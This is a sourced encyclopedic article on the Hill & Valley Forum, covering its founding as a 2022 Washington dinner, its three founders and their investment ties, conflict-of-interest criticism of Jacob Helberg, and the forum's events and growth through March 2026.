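# The Hill & Valley Forum: Its Founding, Organizers and Format

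## How the forum began, 2022 to March 2023

The Hill & Valley Forum is an annual gathering in Washington, D.C., where technology founders and investors meet members of Congress and other federal officials. The group that organizes it uses the same name. *Welcome to the China Hawk Industrial Complex* (Black, 2025) explains that the name combines "Capitol Hill" and "Silicon Valley". Jacob Helberg, a former policy adviser at Google, founded the forum with Christian Garrett and Delian Asparouhov, who both work at venture capital firms, which invest in young companies in return for shares. In March 2026, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, was the keynote speaker at the forum in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) covered that event, and the enemy in its title is China. The forum began as a private dinner that the organizers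 had planned to keep small.

### Washington and Silicon Valley before 2022

When the founders explain why they started the forum, they usually begin with the estrangement between Silicon Valley and the government. Asparouhov's example is Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used artificial intelligence to analyze drone footage. Google abandoned the project in 2018 after its employees revolted. TBPN Digest's *Delian Asparouhov on Hill & Valley Forum* (2025) summarizes an interview in which he also recalled venture capitalists who likened investing in defense to gambling. In a television interview in early 2026, transcribed on Dailymotion, he called Maven the "peak divide" between the two communities, though he placed it a year or two too early. He also said that people in Silicon Valley did not want to work with the government at all, which is too strong, because Palantir, a data-analysis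 company that the billionaire investor Peter Thiel co-founded in the early 2000s, had worked for the government from its first years. Garrett pointed out in the same television interview that Cold War research grants and government contracts had helped build Silicon Valley.

Helberg attributes the distance between Washington and Silicon Valley to culture and age. In a podcast interview, Aleph's *Jacob Helberg on the China Doomsday Scenario* (2024), he contrasted senators in their early sixties, in a city where many people have legal training, with engineers in their early thirties. In Axios's *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"*, he said that people in Washington had seen technology companies as "quasi-sovereigns" with no attachment to the national interest, while much of Silicon Valley had seen Washington as a nuisance. He jokes that the United States had "civil-military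 confusion", a play on civil-military fusion, China's policy of making civilian companies' technology available to its armed forces.

Helberg puts American companies' spending on research and development at almost a trillion dollars a year, far more than the government spends. The American system relies on those companies choosing to work with the government, so if engineers and legislators distrust each other, fewer of their inventions reach the military. On this view, a dinner is a cheap way to start fixing a security problem, though Helberg was making the case for his own event.

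By 2022 some defense tech startups, newer companies that sell software or weapons to the military, had stopped keeping their distance from the Pentagon and wanted it as a customer. Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, had incubated and financed many of them, including Anduril, according to *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, a May 2024 Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald. The Post described such companies as rising but still rare. They had an obvious reason to want acquaintances in Congress, which sets the defense budget.

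TikTok gave the two sides a more immediate subject to discuss. ByteDance, a Chinese company, owns the video app, and US officials feared that the Chinese government could use it to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. The first Trump administration's attempt to ban the app in 2020 caused an outcry in Silicon Valley, and TikTok's investors, including the leaders of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, went to Washington to protect it. Pressure on the app resumed under President Biden, who signed a law in 2022 removing TikTok from government devices. In March 2023, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks told ByteDance that it would move to ban the app unless the Chinese owners sold their stakes, according to a CNBC report published by NBC Chicago, *Venture Investors, U.S. Lawmakers Join Forces to Fight Tiktok & Chinese Influence*.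 TikTok replied that it had stored all new US user data with Oracle, an American company, since October 2022.

### From a book to a dinner

Helberg had left Google in 2020. His job there had included finding news sites that posed as domestic outlets but were run by foreign governments, and he came away convinced that authoritarian states were turning ordinary commercial technology into a weapon. He made this argument in *The Wires of War*, published in October 2021.

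*The Wires of War* describes a "gray war", a conflict that stays below the threshold of open fighting. Helberg later explained to Aleph that the more destructive a weapon is, the less often a state can use it. Nuclear weapons are so destructive that they are of little use in everyday political struggle. A disinformation campaign does far less damage, but a government can run one every day without provoking serious retaliation, and the effects add up. Publishers Weekly's review of the book summarized the two fronts Helberg saw in this war. On the software front, Russia had spread fake news during the 2016 presidential election, and on the hardware front, China was seeking "back-end" control of the internet by making cellphones and building 5G networks.

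The remedies Helberg proposed in *The Wires of War* are the part of the book most relevant to the forum. Kirkus Reviews (2021) listed sanctions on hostile software, a Western alternative to Chinese 5G equipment, and closer cooperation between government and business. The publisher's description said that Silicon Valley could not protect democracy from Beijing, Moscow and Tehran without "a firm partnership with the government" (Simon & Schuster, 2021). Helberg has said he thought it untenable for the technology industry to remain neutral, like Switzerland. A year after the book was published, he was arranging meals that brought together people from the industry and government.

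The book seems to have given Helberg access to members of Congress. According to Helberg, as reported by the Post in the Daily Herald, Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican leader in the House, displayed it on his wall and passed it around to fellow Republicans. The general picture has some outside support, since McCarthy later appointed Helberg to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China.

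Helberg began building the forum in the summer of 2022, according to The Washington Times (2023). The founders told Axios the original idea was a get-together for 40 people, at four tables of ten. Asparouhov said they had not meant it to turn into "this massive thing".

The dinner was planned for 40 people, but more came. It took place in 2022 on Embassy Row, the stretch of Washington where many foreign embassies stand, and the Post put the attendance at about 100 venture capitalists and lawmakers. Helberg gave the same number in an interview that TBPN Digest's *Jacob Helberg on Hill and Valley's 10x growth* (2025) summarizes. That number is a round estimate, and quite possibly Helberg's own in both places. Asparouhov remembers a dinner of 30 to 40 people that quickly grew, with 12 or 13 elected officials at the first one. His smaller figure probably reflects the plan. If his count of officials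 and the Post's total are both about right, roughly one guest in eight held elected office.

That evening had a narrower purpose than the forum's later reputation suggests. At the dinner, according to the Post, legislators got to know companies that wanted to sell defense technology to the federal government. The Post does not mention TikTok as a theme of the meal. Black likewise describes an event that began with ties between the defense and technology sectors and moved towards countering China as it grew. Helberg's book was already about China and Russia, and by the next dinner China was the main subject.

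### The Library of Congress dinner

The public first heard of the group on March 17, 2023, when the Wall Street Journal reported that it was planning a private dinner for the following Wednesday. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley and Capitol Hill Build an Anti-China Alliance* quotes part of the article. The Journal reported that Helberg was leading an effort to build a bipartisan alliance of China hawks, people who favor a confrontational policy towards China, and was meeting lawmakers every couple of weeks to urge them to ban TikTok. He told the newspaper that the app was China's "most potent espionage operation" against the United States. A TikTok spokesperson told CNBC that there was "no truth" to this.

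The dinner took place at the Library of Congress on March 22. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, was due to testify before the House Energy and Commerce Committee the next day, and TikTok had brought a group of its video creators to Washington to defend the app. The organizers said that the timing was coincidental, according to Bloomberg News' *China Hawks Dine on Seared Branzino And Lament Threat to US* (2023). They may have picked the date by chance, but Helberg took advantage of it. Two days before the dinner, he told The Washington Times that he planned to encourage lawmakers to dismiss Chew's pleas, and he predicted that Chew would use technical jargon "to confuse and distract lawmakers". Helberg thought the real issue was that Chinese law obliges companies to comply with the state's intelligence requests and to keep quiet about it.

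According to advance reports, McCarthy, by then Speaker of the House, was due to speak. The organizers also expected Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, and Representative Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Other lawmakers who planned to attend, including Senators Marco Rubio, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, had written bills aimed at TikTok or at foreign technology more broadly. Reports published after the event confirmed fewer names. Bloomberg reported that McCarthy was at the cocktail hour and that Brendan Carr, a federal communications commissioner and frequent critic of TikTok, was on the guest list. The Washington Times later confirmed that Gallagher had attended.

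Over cocktails, founders of AI startups asked lobbyists, "Are you from the Hill or the Valley?" One group of guests argued for a kind of national guard of technologists, ready for a pandemic or a Chinese cyberattack. Two investors, one of them Thiel, then gave the speeches that made the news. The event was private, and Bloomberg's accounts of both speeches came from people in the room. Those who described Thiel's speech were not authorized to give details to the press. The quotations therefore come from guests' memories or notes and cover only parts of the speeches.

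Thiel spoke at the start of dinner. He compared the relationship between the United States and China to a codependent marriage in which "endless talk therapy" does not help, cited Apple's deep ties to China, and complained that Silicon Valley no longer worked on "the hard technologies". He likened TikTok to homelessness, "a really obvious problem" that the country should have solved long ago. But he said homelessness had also become "an all-purpose excuse" for doing nothing about anything else, and that there was a similar risk with TikTok. He seems to have wanted lawmakers to deal with the app but worried that they would stop there.

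Vinod Khosla, another prominent venture capitalist, spoke after Thiel and focused on AI. He said the world was not paying enough attention to how much more "winner-take-all" the economy had become, and that the United States and its allies needed to cement their technological lead over China. "The really scary technology is AI technology," he told the guests, because whoever dominated it would have "huge economic power". ChatGPT was then less than four months old. Khosla's firm was an investor in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so he stood to gain if Washington treated American AI companies as a national asset, though that does not make his warning wrong.

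Attendance figures for the evening, like those for 2022, are uncertain. The Journal's figure of about 200 and the Washington Times's "200-plus" were estimates published before the dinner. On April 2, a further article in The Washington Times (2023) reported that the dinner had drawn more than 200 people, but it attributed the number to Helberg, an organizer, and there appears to have been no independent count. The figure is plausible, and it would make the second dinner about twice the size of the first. Asparouhov told the newspaper that he expected more events that year, and a podcast.

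### The founding date

It would be easy to date the forum to March 2023, when newspapers first reported on it, but the evidence for an earlier start is good. Gallagher told The Washington Times in March 2023 that the forum's first event "last fall" had impressed him. This is the most useful testimony on the question, because it dates from only a few months after the dinner and comes from someone outside the organizing group. It also fits with a bilingual summary of the Journal's report, 6do.world's *技术优势重要性远在国家安全之上*, in which the Library of Congress dinner is the coalition's second event. (The summary gets Helberg's first name wrong in one place, so it would not carry much weight alone.)

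The forum's own numbering also implies that it began in 2022. In the podcast notes to Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett's *Hill & Valley 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025), the organizers billed the 2025 event as the fourth annual forum, and the Office of the Speaker of the House (2026) called the next one the fifth. With one forum a year, counting back from either gives 2022. If the Library of Congress dinner had been the first, 2026 would have been only the fourth. Garrett said on television in early 2026 that the forum "started as a small dinner in 2022".

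Black wrote in May 2025 that the event came into being "four years ago", which would put its start in 2021. No other account supports that date, and Helberg had not yet begun organizing. "Fourth annual" probably became "four years ago". On the forum's website, *Why We're Here* mentions only "a small set of conversations" and gives no year, and the list of past events on *Hill and Valley Forum 2025* goes back only to 2024.

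The first dinner probably took place in the fall of 2022, with the public debut under the name following in March 2023. It is less clear whether the guests on Embassy Row knew that they were at something called Hill & Valley. Helberg has said that the first version was hard to name because it did not really exist yet, and the Journal wrote in March 2023 that the group "is calling itself" the Hill & Valley Forum, which suggests that the name was still new. The 2023 dinner was closed to outsiders, and the Post describes the May 2024 forum as the first one open to the public.

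## The three organizers, the money and their interests

All three founders have worked for companies or investment firms that stand to gain when the government buys more from startups. Those jobs gave them the contacts and money to build the forum, and are also the source of much of the suspicion about it.

### The founders' careers and firms

Helberg's background is in policy. Before he joined Google in 2016, he was on the founding team of GeoQuant, which uses AI to assess political risk, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile but detailed profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. His system at Google for catching disguised foreign news sites was called Good Neighbor Policy, and he told the Post, in the report carried by the Daily Herald, that colleagues jokingly called it JacobCare. After Google, he held part-time posts at Stanford and several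 think tanks. One of them, the Center for a New American Security, has received more than $8 million from defense contractors since 2019, by the Revolving Door Project's count.

He then joined the US-China commission, where he served until 2024. A biography on the Milken Institute's *Jacob Helberg* page dates his service from 2022, while the Revolving Door Project gives 2023. The later date seems more likely, since the Wall Street Journal, in the passage quoted on Slashdot, called him the commission's newest member in March 2023. He was already running the forum when, Black reports, he also became senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, in August 2023, a job he held until 2025.

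Helberg's main contribution to the forum was access to lawmakers. The Post reported that during his campaign against TikTok he flew to Washington three times a week and invited lawmakers to his home in Miami. By March 2024, he said, he had spoken to more than 100 members of Congress about the app. He had connections in both parties. He raised money from other donors for Pete Buttigieg's Democratic presidential campaign in the 2020 election cycle, and in the 2024 cycle he gave $1 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee supporting Trump, and $844,600 to a joint fundraising committee for Trump's campaign and the Republican Party. He was also close to the investors. His husband, Keith Rabois, attended the 2022 dinner as a top partner at Founders Fund and is now a managing director at Khosla Ventures, which Vinod Khosla runs.

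Garrett is a partner at 137 Ventures. The firm's portfolio includes SpaceX, Anduril, the manufacturer Hadrian and the financial technology company Ramp, according to Axios. SpaceX and Anduril both sell to the Pentagon. 137 Ventures helped pay for the 2023 dinner, which is Garrett's best-documented contribution to the forum. He told Axios that the forum brings together people in Silicon Valley who usually compete, and an investor with stakes in many companies is well placed to invite them.

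Asparouhov invests in startups as a partner at Founders Fund and also started one, Varda Space Industries, which manufactures materials in orbit. He is the only one of the three who fits both parts of the forum's usual phrase, "founders and investors". He told Axios that the forum had "helped embolden" startups' turn towards national security work. Neither he nor Garrett has said publicly which guests he recruited, so any account of how they divided the work is a guess based on their jobs.

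The founders' business ties show up in the choice of speakers. In January 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Palantir execs to headline Hill & Valley Forum* named seven people from industry who would speak that March. Five of them came from organizations with a direct link to one of the founders:

| Speaker | Organization | Link to a founder |
|---|---|---|
| Trae Stephens | Anduril | In the portfolio of Garrett's firm |
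| Eric Glyman | Ramp | In the portfolio of Garrett's firm |
| Shyam Sankar | Palantir | Helberg's former employer |
| Brad Lightcap | OpenAI | Helberg planned to keep a stake |
| Vinod Khosla | Khosla Ventures | Employs Helberg's husband |
| Young Liu | Foxconn | None reported |
| Cristiano Amon | Qualcomm | None reported |

This was an early announcement, not the full program, and any conference on technology and defense might invite these prominent companies. Still, a meeting at the forum between a senator and an executive from a company in Garrett's portfolio could raise the value of his investment.

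### Who has paid for the events

The best-documented funding is for the dinner at the Library of Congress in March 2023. The Journal reported a few days beforehand that 137 Ventures, Founders Fund and Helberg himself were paying. The day after the dinner, Bloomberg News named Founders Fund, 137 Ventures and Caffeine Capital. The two lists are compatible. Bloomberg added Caffeine Capital in an update to its article, which suggests that the name came to light late. Its phrase "financial backing" also does not rule out that Helberg paid a share. Neither report gave an amount. Both lists show two of the founders' employers paying for a dinner at which their partners and portfolio companies could meet members of Congress.

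It is unclear who paid for the first dinner, on Embassy Row. The Post wrote that the supper club "would eventually receive funding" from Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, so the firm probably began funding it after that evening. Founders Fund was a sponsor of the dinner again in May 2024.

There is less information about later years. The Revolving Door Project wrote in August 2026 that Palantir sponsors the forum's annual event, but did not say in which years or for how much. Axios published a photograph of the founders at the 2025 forum with the credit "Getty Images for 137 Ventures". Agencies generally use that wording when a client has commissioned the pictures, so Garrett's firm was probably still covering some costs that year.

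The organizers have not published a full list of sponsors, a budget or the terms of admission. The Post described the 2024 forum as sold out, but that does not establish whether guests bought tickets, received free invitations or came as part of a sponsor's package. The distinction matters for members of Congress because ethics rules limit the gifts and meals they may accept.

### The Hill & Valley Forum Foundation

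In its first years, the forum seems to have been an informal project of its founders and their firms. Its website now names the Hill & Valley Forum Foundation as the organization behind it. The forum's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* lists three kinds of work by the foundation: public panels and published conversations, delegations that connect American leaders with counterparts abroad, and private discussions among small groups of policymakers, founders and investors. The private discussions continue the original dinners. Elsewhere on the site, the forum says its early conversations revealed the need for a "neutral, credible forum". The site does not name the foundation's directors or donors, so the claim to neutrality is hard to check.

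TBPN Digest's *Hill & Valley Forum preview* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 interview with Garrett and Asparouhov, describes the forum as newly registered as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. This is the only available statement about the forum's legal status, and it needs confirmation from an official record because the summary appears to be machine-made and misspells one speaker's name, Trae Stephens, as "Trey Stevens". The summary also mentions a possible conversion to a for-profit company, which may well have been a joke.

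If the forum is a 501(c)(3), donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The organization may not support candidates for office, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. The lobbying limit could matter because the same summary describes legislation as the intended output of the 2026 event. Convening legislators and publishing policy papers are usually allowed, but urging legislators to vote for a particular bill counts as lobbying.

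Most charities must also file an annual return, Form 990, which lists their directors, income and spending, although the public copy can leave out donors' names. No return from the foundation appears to be public, though it may be too new to have had to file one. Until a return is published, outsiders cannot tell who sits on the foundation's board, whether any of the three founders draws a salary, or how much the forum costs.

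### The conflict-of-interest charge

Most criticism of the organizers' interests has focused on Helberg, who advised Congress on China for more than a year while working for a military contractor. The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* laid out this criticism at length in March 2024, just after the House passed the bill to force TikTok's sale. William Hartung, who studies the defense industry at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, called Helberg's position "a clear conflict-of-interest".

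Hartung reasoned that if Congress came to see China as a mortal enemy, it would pay technology companies to build new weapons and software quickly, and Palantir would get some of that money. His argument does not depend on Palantir gaining from the sale of a video app, from which it had nothing obvious to gain. Palantir's executives had made a similar connection between China and the company's business. Sankar, then its chief operating officer, told investors in 2023 that Palantir had China in mind as it expanded in the Western Pacific. Karp told them that as the Chinese threat grew more real, "the more battle-tested and real your software has to be". Palantir more than doubled its spending on lobbying that year, to $5 million, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Las Vegas Sun (2024).

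The experts The Intercept consulted did not think the law barred Helberg from the commission. Scott Amey, the general counsel of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said "This is the way Washington works", though he thought lobbying for the TikTok bill raised "some red flags". He wanted Helberg to make clear whether he was speaking as an adviser to Congress or to Karp. Helberg's biography on the commission's website began with the Palantir job, but nobody mentioned the company at a commission hearing in February 2024, where he called TikTok "a scourge". Shana Marshall, who studies the arms industry at George Washington University, blamed the system more than Helberg. In her view, advisory boards of this kind exist partly to let companies help make policy.

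Helberg responded in the Times report that he recused himself from any commission work involving contracts that could give Palantir an advantage. That addresses the risk of an official steering business to an employer. Hartung was worried that an official with an interest in a hostile policy would help persuade Congress to adopt it. Recusal from contract work does not address that concern, which relates to the commission's main work of advising on policy.

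Helberg came closer to a flat denial in April 2024, when he and Khosla signed a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that they did not "stand to gain or lose anything" from the TikTok bill and were speaking as private citizens. Given his firm's stake in OpenAI, Khosla's claim is true at best of the bill taken alone. Whether the claim was true of Helberg depends on what he owned at the time. According to the Revolving Door Project, his 2025 financial disclosure included Meta and Alphabet, whose Instagram and YouTube compete with TikTok, but that does not establish that he held them a year earlier.

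In May 2024 he gave the Post a different defense. Companies profited from making weapons in the Second World War, he said, and "didn't the whole country benefit even more?" He was conceding that the companies gain and arguing that the policy should be judged on its merits. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but it gives lawmakers a reason to also seek advice from people without a stake. Gallagher, a co-sponsor of the TikTok bill and one of the lawmakers closest to the forum, had by then taken a stake himself by resigning from the House in April 2024 to join Palantir.

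### Helberg in government

Trump chose Helberg as under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment, and the Senate confirmed him on October 7, 2025. Surf Wiki's *Under Secretary of State for Economic Growth, Energy, and the Environment* gives October 16 as the date he took office, while Watermark Out News' *Vance swears in gay State Department official* (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance swore him in on October 17. A photograph of the ceremony supports the second date, but new officials sometimes take a formal oath before the ceremony, so both dates may be correct.

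Helberg's 2025 disclosure had 1,614 entries under "other assets and income", and the Revolving Door Project puts his reported assets at between $112 million and more than $426 million. He agreed to sell his Palantir shares, worth between $100,001 and $250,000, but planned to keep his stakes in OpenAI, Anduril and SpaceX (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role*, 2025). He retained interests in Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures as well. As a senior diplomat, he therefore has a financial interest in a firm that sponsored the forum's dinners. Senators did not discuss these conflicts in any depth at his confirmation hearing in June (Shaw, *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy*, 2025).

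Helberg has since certified, in the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification*, that he completed the resignations and sales his ethics agreement required, closed his consulting firm and received no waivers. The form is his own declaration, though a deliberate falsehood in it would be a crime. He also promises to stay out of "particular matters" that would directly affect his own finances, or in which his husband's employer or a recent employer of his own is a party.

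The legal term "particular matters" covers decisions about specific parties or a narrow, identifiable group, such as a contract or a rule for one industry, but not broad policy, so the gap in his earlier recusal remains. He would have to step aside from a decision about a grant to OpenAI, but probably not from the general design of a program that might help every American AI company, including those he part-owns. In December 2025 he launched Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to build supply chains for AI with allied and partner countries.

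His public role in the forum has shrunk. The Times named him as the organizer of the 2024 event, and in July 2025, as a nominee, he was still giving interviews on the forum's behalf alongside his co-founders. By January 2026 Garrett and Asparouhov were speaking for it without him. TBPN Digest reports that the forum hired full-time staff after he left for government, which suggests he had been doing much of the work himself. The organizers told Axios that month that he was "likely to make an appearance" at the March event, this time as one of the government officials the forum exists to attract. His certification does not list the positions he resigned, and it is not public whether he ever held a formal post at the foundation or still has a say in how his co-founders run it.

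## Format, venues and growth from 2024 to 2026

The first two forums were dinners. In 2024 the organizers added a daytime conference, and since then they have planned each annual forum as a series of short talks and panels that reporters can cover, followed by a private dinner. *The Hill & Valley Forum Announces New Slate of Speakers* (Weekly Voice, 2026), a press release the organizers wrote in March 2026, when the forum was in its fifth year, describes the daytime program as "entering its third year".

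### How an event works: the 2024 forum

The 2024 forum took place at the US Capitol on May 1. A week earlier, The Washington Times (2024) reported that it would have daytime panels and an evening reception, and would focus on AI security. Officials from the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security were due to meet executives from Palantir and Anduril. NYU's *A.I. Leaders Press Advantage With Congress as China Tensions Rise* (2024), an item about Helberg as an NYU graduate, gave an expected turnout of more than 100 technology chiefs and investors. This excludes lawmakers, their staff and the press, so the total was presumably higher.

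The Post, in a report carried by the Daily Herald, called this the group's first public event. It was public only in the sense that reporters could attend and the organizers put recordings online two weeks later. In a March 2026 press release, the organizers still compared the forum with other "private" gatherings.

A typical session put one member of Congress with two or three people from the industry for a little under half an hour. PodcastAI's *The Hill & Valley* lists a 24-minute session in which Senator Cory Booker discussed the route to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) with Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. It also lists a 28-minute session with Senator Lindsey Graham, Roelof Botha of Sequoia Capital and the investor Daniel Gross.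 In another session, Helberg talked to Vinod Khosla and Senator Todd Young about the technological and economic contest with China. The Post noted that Senator Kyrsten Sinema was the only woman among the panelists.

No journalist moderated the panels. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, said this might explain their "odd quality" and found them largely unstructured. Newcomer and Renbarger (2024), in *Silicon Valley on the Hill*, also wrote that the organizers chose investors, members of Congress and Helberg as moderators over the many journalists present. Journalists can be expected to favor journalists as moderators, but Newcomer and Renbarger had an example to support their view. The organizers played a recorded message from Donald Trump, who opposed the TikTok bill that Helberg had spent more than a year promoting. Renbarger, who was in the room, heard little about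 that disagreement from the stage, though an outside interviewer would probably have raised it.

Accounts of how long the forum lasted seem to conflict. NYU's notice, written three weeks beforehand, advertised a "daylong conference and private dinner", while Responsible Statecraft described a "four-hour-long event". Most likely, the public sessions took about four hours and the reception and dinner filled the evening. The recordings are consistent with this, since four hours is enough for eight to ten sessions of the usual length. This is hard to confirm without a timed program, and the organizers may also have planned a longer day in April than they held in May.

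The dinner was private. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, appeared there but not on the daytime stage, according to Newcomer and Renbarger. But the organizers released some of the speeches, including 29 minutes of remarks by Alex Karp of Palantir and Representative Ritchie Torres, and six minutes by Helberg.

### The 2025 forum and the protest against Karp

On April 30, 2025, the forum filled a 450-seat theater in the Capitol Visitor Center, the underground complex next to the Capitol. Newcomer's *In Washington, Silicon Valley's Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus* called it the largest so far. It was also much longer than the 2024 forum. Responsible Statecraft's *Tech bros go to Washington* reported that it lasted nearly 12 hours, about three times its figure for the year before, though the comparison overstates the change if the 12 hours included any of the evening.

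More than 40 people spoke, ten of them elected members of Congress, by Black's count. Newcomer and Renbarger had counted 19 elected officials on stage in 2024. The two counts may not use the same rules, but the program appears to have grown while the number of legislators on it fell. Trump had returned to office in January, and members of his administration took some of the speaking time. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, spoke for 23 minutes about energy and minerals. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, shared a panel with Asparouhov, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Ruth Porat of Google.

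The organizers' theme was "Rebuilding Industrial Power in the AI Era", according to the forum's page of past events. It covered electricity, mining and factories as well as weapons and software. The page does not reliably show which sessions took place in which year, because all three session titles it lists for 2024 appear again under 2025. One of them is a talk on "AI factories" by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and a 2025 headliner.

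Karp's session that day drew the most attention. The notes in *The Hill & Valley Forum Podcast* (Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett) name only Helberg alongside Karp, so Helberg was probably the interviewer. He was also Karp's adviser, which made the session an extreme case of the forum's preference for insiders as moderators.

About five minutes in, a woman in the audience shouted that Palantir's technology was killing Palestinians, including members of her family. Karp asked if she wanted to hear his answer, and she told him to go ahead. When she repeated the accusation, he replied, "Mostly terrorists, that's true." Guards or staff eventually removed her, and a second protester shouted briefly. After the first woman had gone, Karp told the audience that she was an unwitting product of "an evil force, Hamas", and that overwhelming Western military strength was the best way to keep deaths down.

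Combs reported in *Palantir's Alex Karp tells pro-Palestine protester she is 'product of an evil* that the exchange lasted about ten minutes, but the podcast's timestamps suggest it was shorter. The organizers gave the disruption its own entry at 4:58, and the conversation moves on to Palantir's management at 11:23. The protest and Karp's response together therefore took less than six and a half minutes, unless the organizers trimmed the recording.

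Axios reported that the dinner that year was at Union Station in Washington and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave remarks. TBPN Digest's *Erik Torenberg on the state of tech media* (2025), a summary of a broadcast from the forum, describes the dinner as strictly off the record and gives the attendance as 17 Republicans and 17 Democrats. If all 34 were members of Congress, more than three times as many legislators attended the dinner as spoke on stage, and most of the contact between legislators and the industry would have been off the record.

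### The "Winning the AI Race" summit

Less than three months later, on July 23, the forum hosted another event in Washington, the "Winning the AI Race" summit, with *All-In*, a popular podcast presented by technology investors. One of the presenters, David Sacks, was also Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The summit took place in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium, where President Franklin D. Roosevelt announced military conscription in 1940 and the founding members of NATO signed their treaty in 1949.

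The summit borrowed its format from the podcast. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, described the hosts sitting on plush white chairs in front of American flags, with patriotic music and videos of data centers between conversations. The forum's three founders joined the podcasters on stage to interview a series of guests, including Vice President JD Vance, Huang, and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD. Goldman put the audience at several hundred.

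The main subject was the AI Action Plan, a 28-page document with more than 90 recommendations that the administration released that day. The summit served as a launch party for the plan, and Goldman treats it as one. Sacks, who was among those asking questions, had produced the plan with Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser. Helberg, another questioner, was waiting for the Senate to confirm him to a post in the same administration.

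Trump spoke last and then signed documents on stage. Goldman (2025) wrote in the next day's newsletter, *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, that the president had signed the plan itself, but the photograph above the article shows an executive order. TBPN Digest's *Zak Kukoff breaks down Trump's AI Action Plan, three executive orders* (2025) more precisely reports that he signed three orders at the event. The summary places the signing at "the Hill and Valley Forum", but the organizers do not seem to count the summit as one of their annual forums, because their numbering skips it.

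### The 2026 forum

The organizers returned to the Mellon Auditorium on March 24, 2026. In January, Garrett and Asparouhov had said they expected roughly 1,000 people, according to TBPN Digest. That was more than twice as many as the Capitol theater could seat. They also chose a week when Congress was in session, so that lawmakers would be in town and could act quickly on what they heard.

Responsible Statecraft's *Iran is real, but defense techies still prefer war gaming China* describes executives, investors and officials waiting in lines along Constitution Avenue on the day of the forum. The first investor the reporter met in the lobby welcomed them to "the superbowl of defense tech", and several founders gave out business cards while talking about the war with Iran. Much of the forum's business seems to happen in places like that lobby, where people can make deals while the program runs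 next door.

Some of the 25 sessions followed the pattern of 2024, such as a conversation between Senator Jim Banks and Shyam Sankar of Palantir about China's defense industry. Others were speeches, including Johnson's keynote and an address by Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens that Munis lists as "Broken Bureaucracies vs. The Tyranny of Technologists". Bloomberg's *Big Tech Shows Off Dimon and Ties to Trump* (2026) lists Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, among the headliners, a sign that the forum was attracting people from well outside defense tech.

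The official theme was the country's 250th anniversary and what American technology should achieve next. The press release announced new sessions on the space economy, critical minerals, biotech supply chains and European industry. Bloomberg, cited in PYMNTS's *CEOs' Meeting With DC Lawmakers Shows Growing Big Tech Influence*, noted that the forum, once focused mainly on defense, had widened its scope. Garrett and Asparouhov wanted more guests from allied countries, including Young Liu of the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, but planned to keep 85 to 90 percent of the event domestic.

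None of the 25 sessions was about the war with Iran, although the United States was fighting it at the time and the military was using software from companies whose executives were attending. Some speakers raised the war anyway. The omission may partly reflect the usual practice of settling a conference program well in advance, though the organizers had announced new speakers and sessions only two weeks before the event.

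Richard Painter, the chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, criticized the forum's format in Jewish World Review's *Trump tech alliance*. He compared it with the Aspen Security Forum, where officials also meet corporate donors and companies seeking contracts. Painter said academics at Aspen at least provide a buffer between the two groups, which Hill & Valley lacks. The organizers said they would stream every panel live, but the stream would not cover conversations in the lobby or at the dinner, which they had again planned for the evening. After the article appeared, Helberg, by then at the State Department, said he had not been involved in organizing the conference.

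The press release also claimed, without giving a number, that the forum brings together more sitting members of Congress than any other private gathering, including the World Economic Forum and the Munich Security Conference. The claim could be true, but the turnout would reflect the forum's location more than its influence, because legislators can attend an event in Washington between votes but have to fly across the Atlantic to reach Davos or Munich.

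### How fast the forum has grown

The figures below come from organizers, advance notices and reporters, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Venue | Size | Form | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2022 | Embassy Row | About 100 reported; Asparouhov recalls 30 to 40 | Private dinner | Defense tech and government |
| March 22, 2023 | Library of Congress | More than 200 reported, by Helberg | Private dinner | China, TikTok and AI |
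| May 1, 2024 | US Capitol | More than 100 tech chiefs and investors expected | Panels and private dinner | AI and national security |
| April 30, 2025 | Capitol Visitor Center; dinner at Union Station | Hundreds reported, in a 450-seat theater | Daylong conference and private dinner | Rebuilding industrial power |
| July 23, 2025 | Mellon Auditorium | Several hundred reported | Summit hosted with *All-In* | AI Action Plan |
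| March 24, 2026 | Mellon Auditorium | About 1,000 expected | Daylong conference; dinner planned | 250th anniversary, industry and allies |

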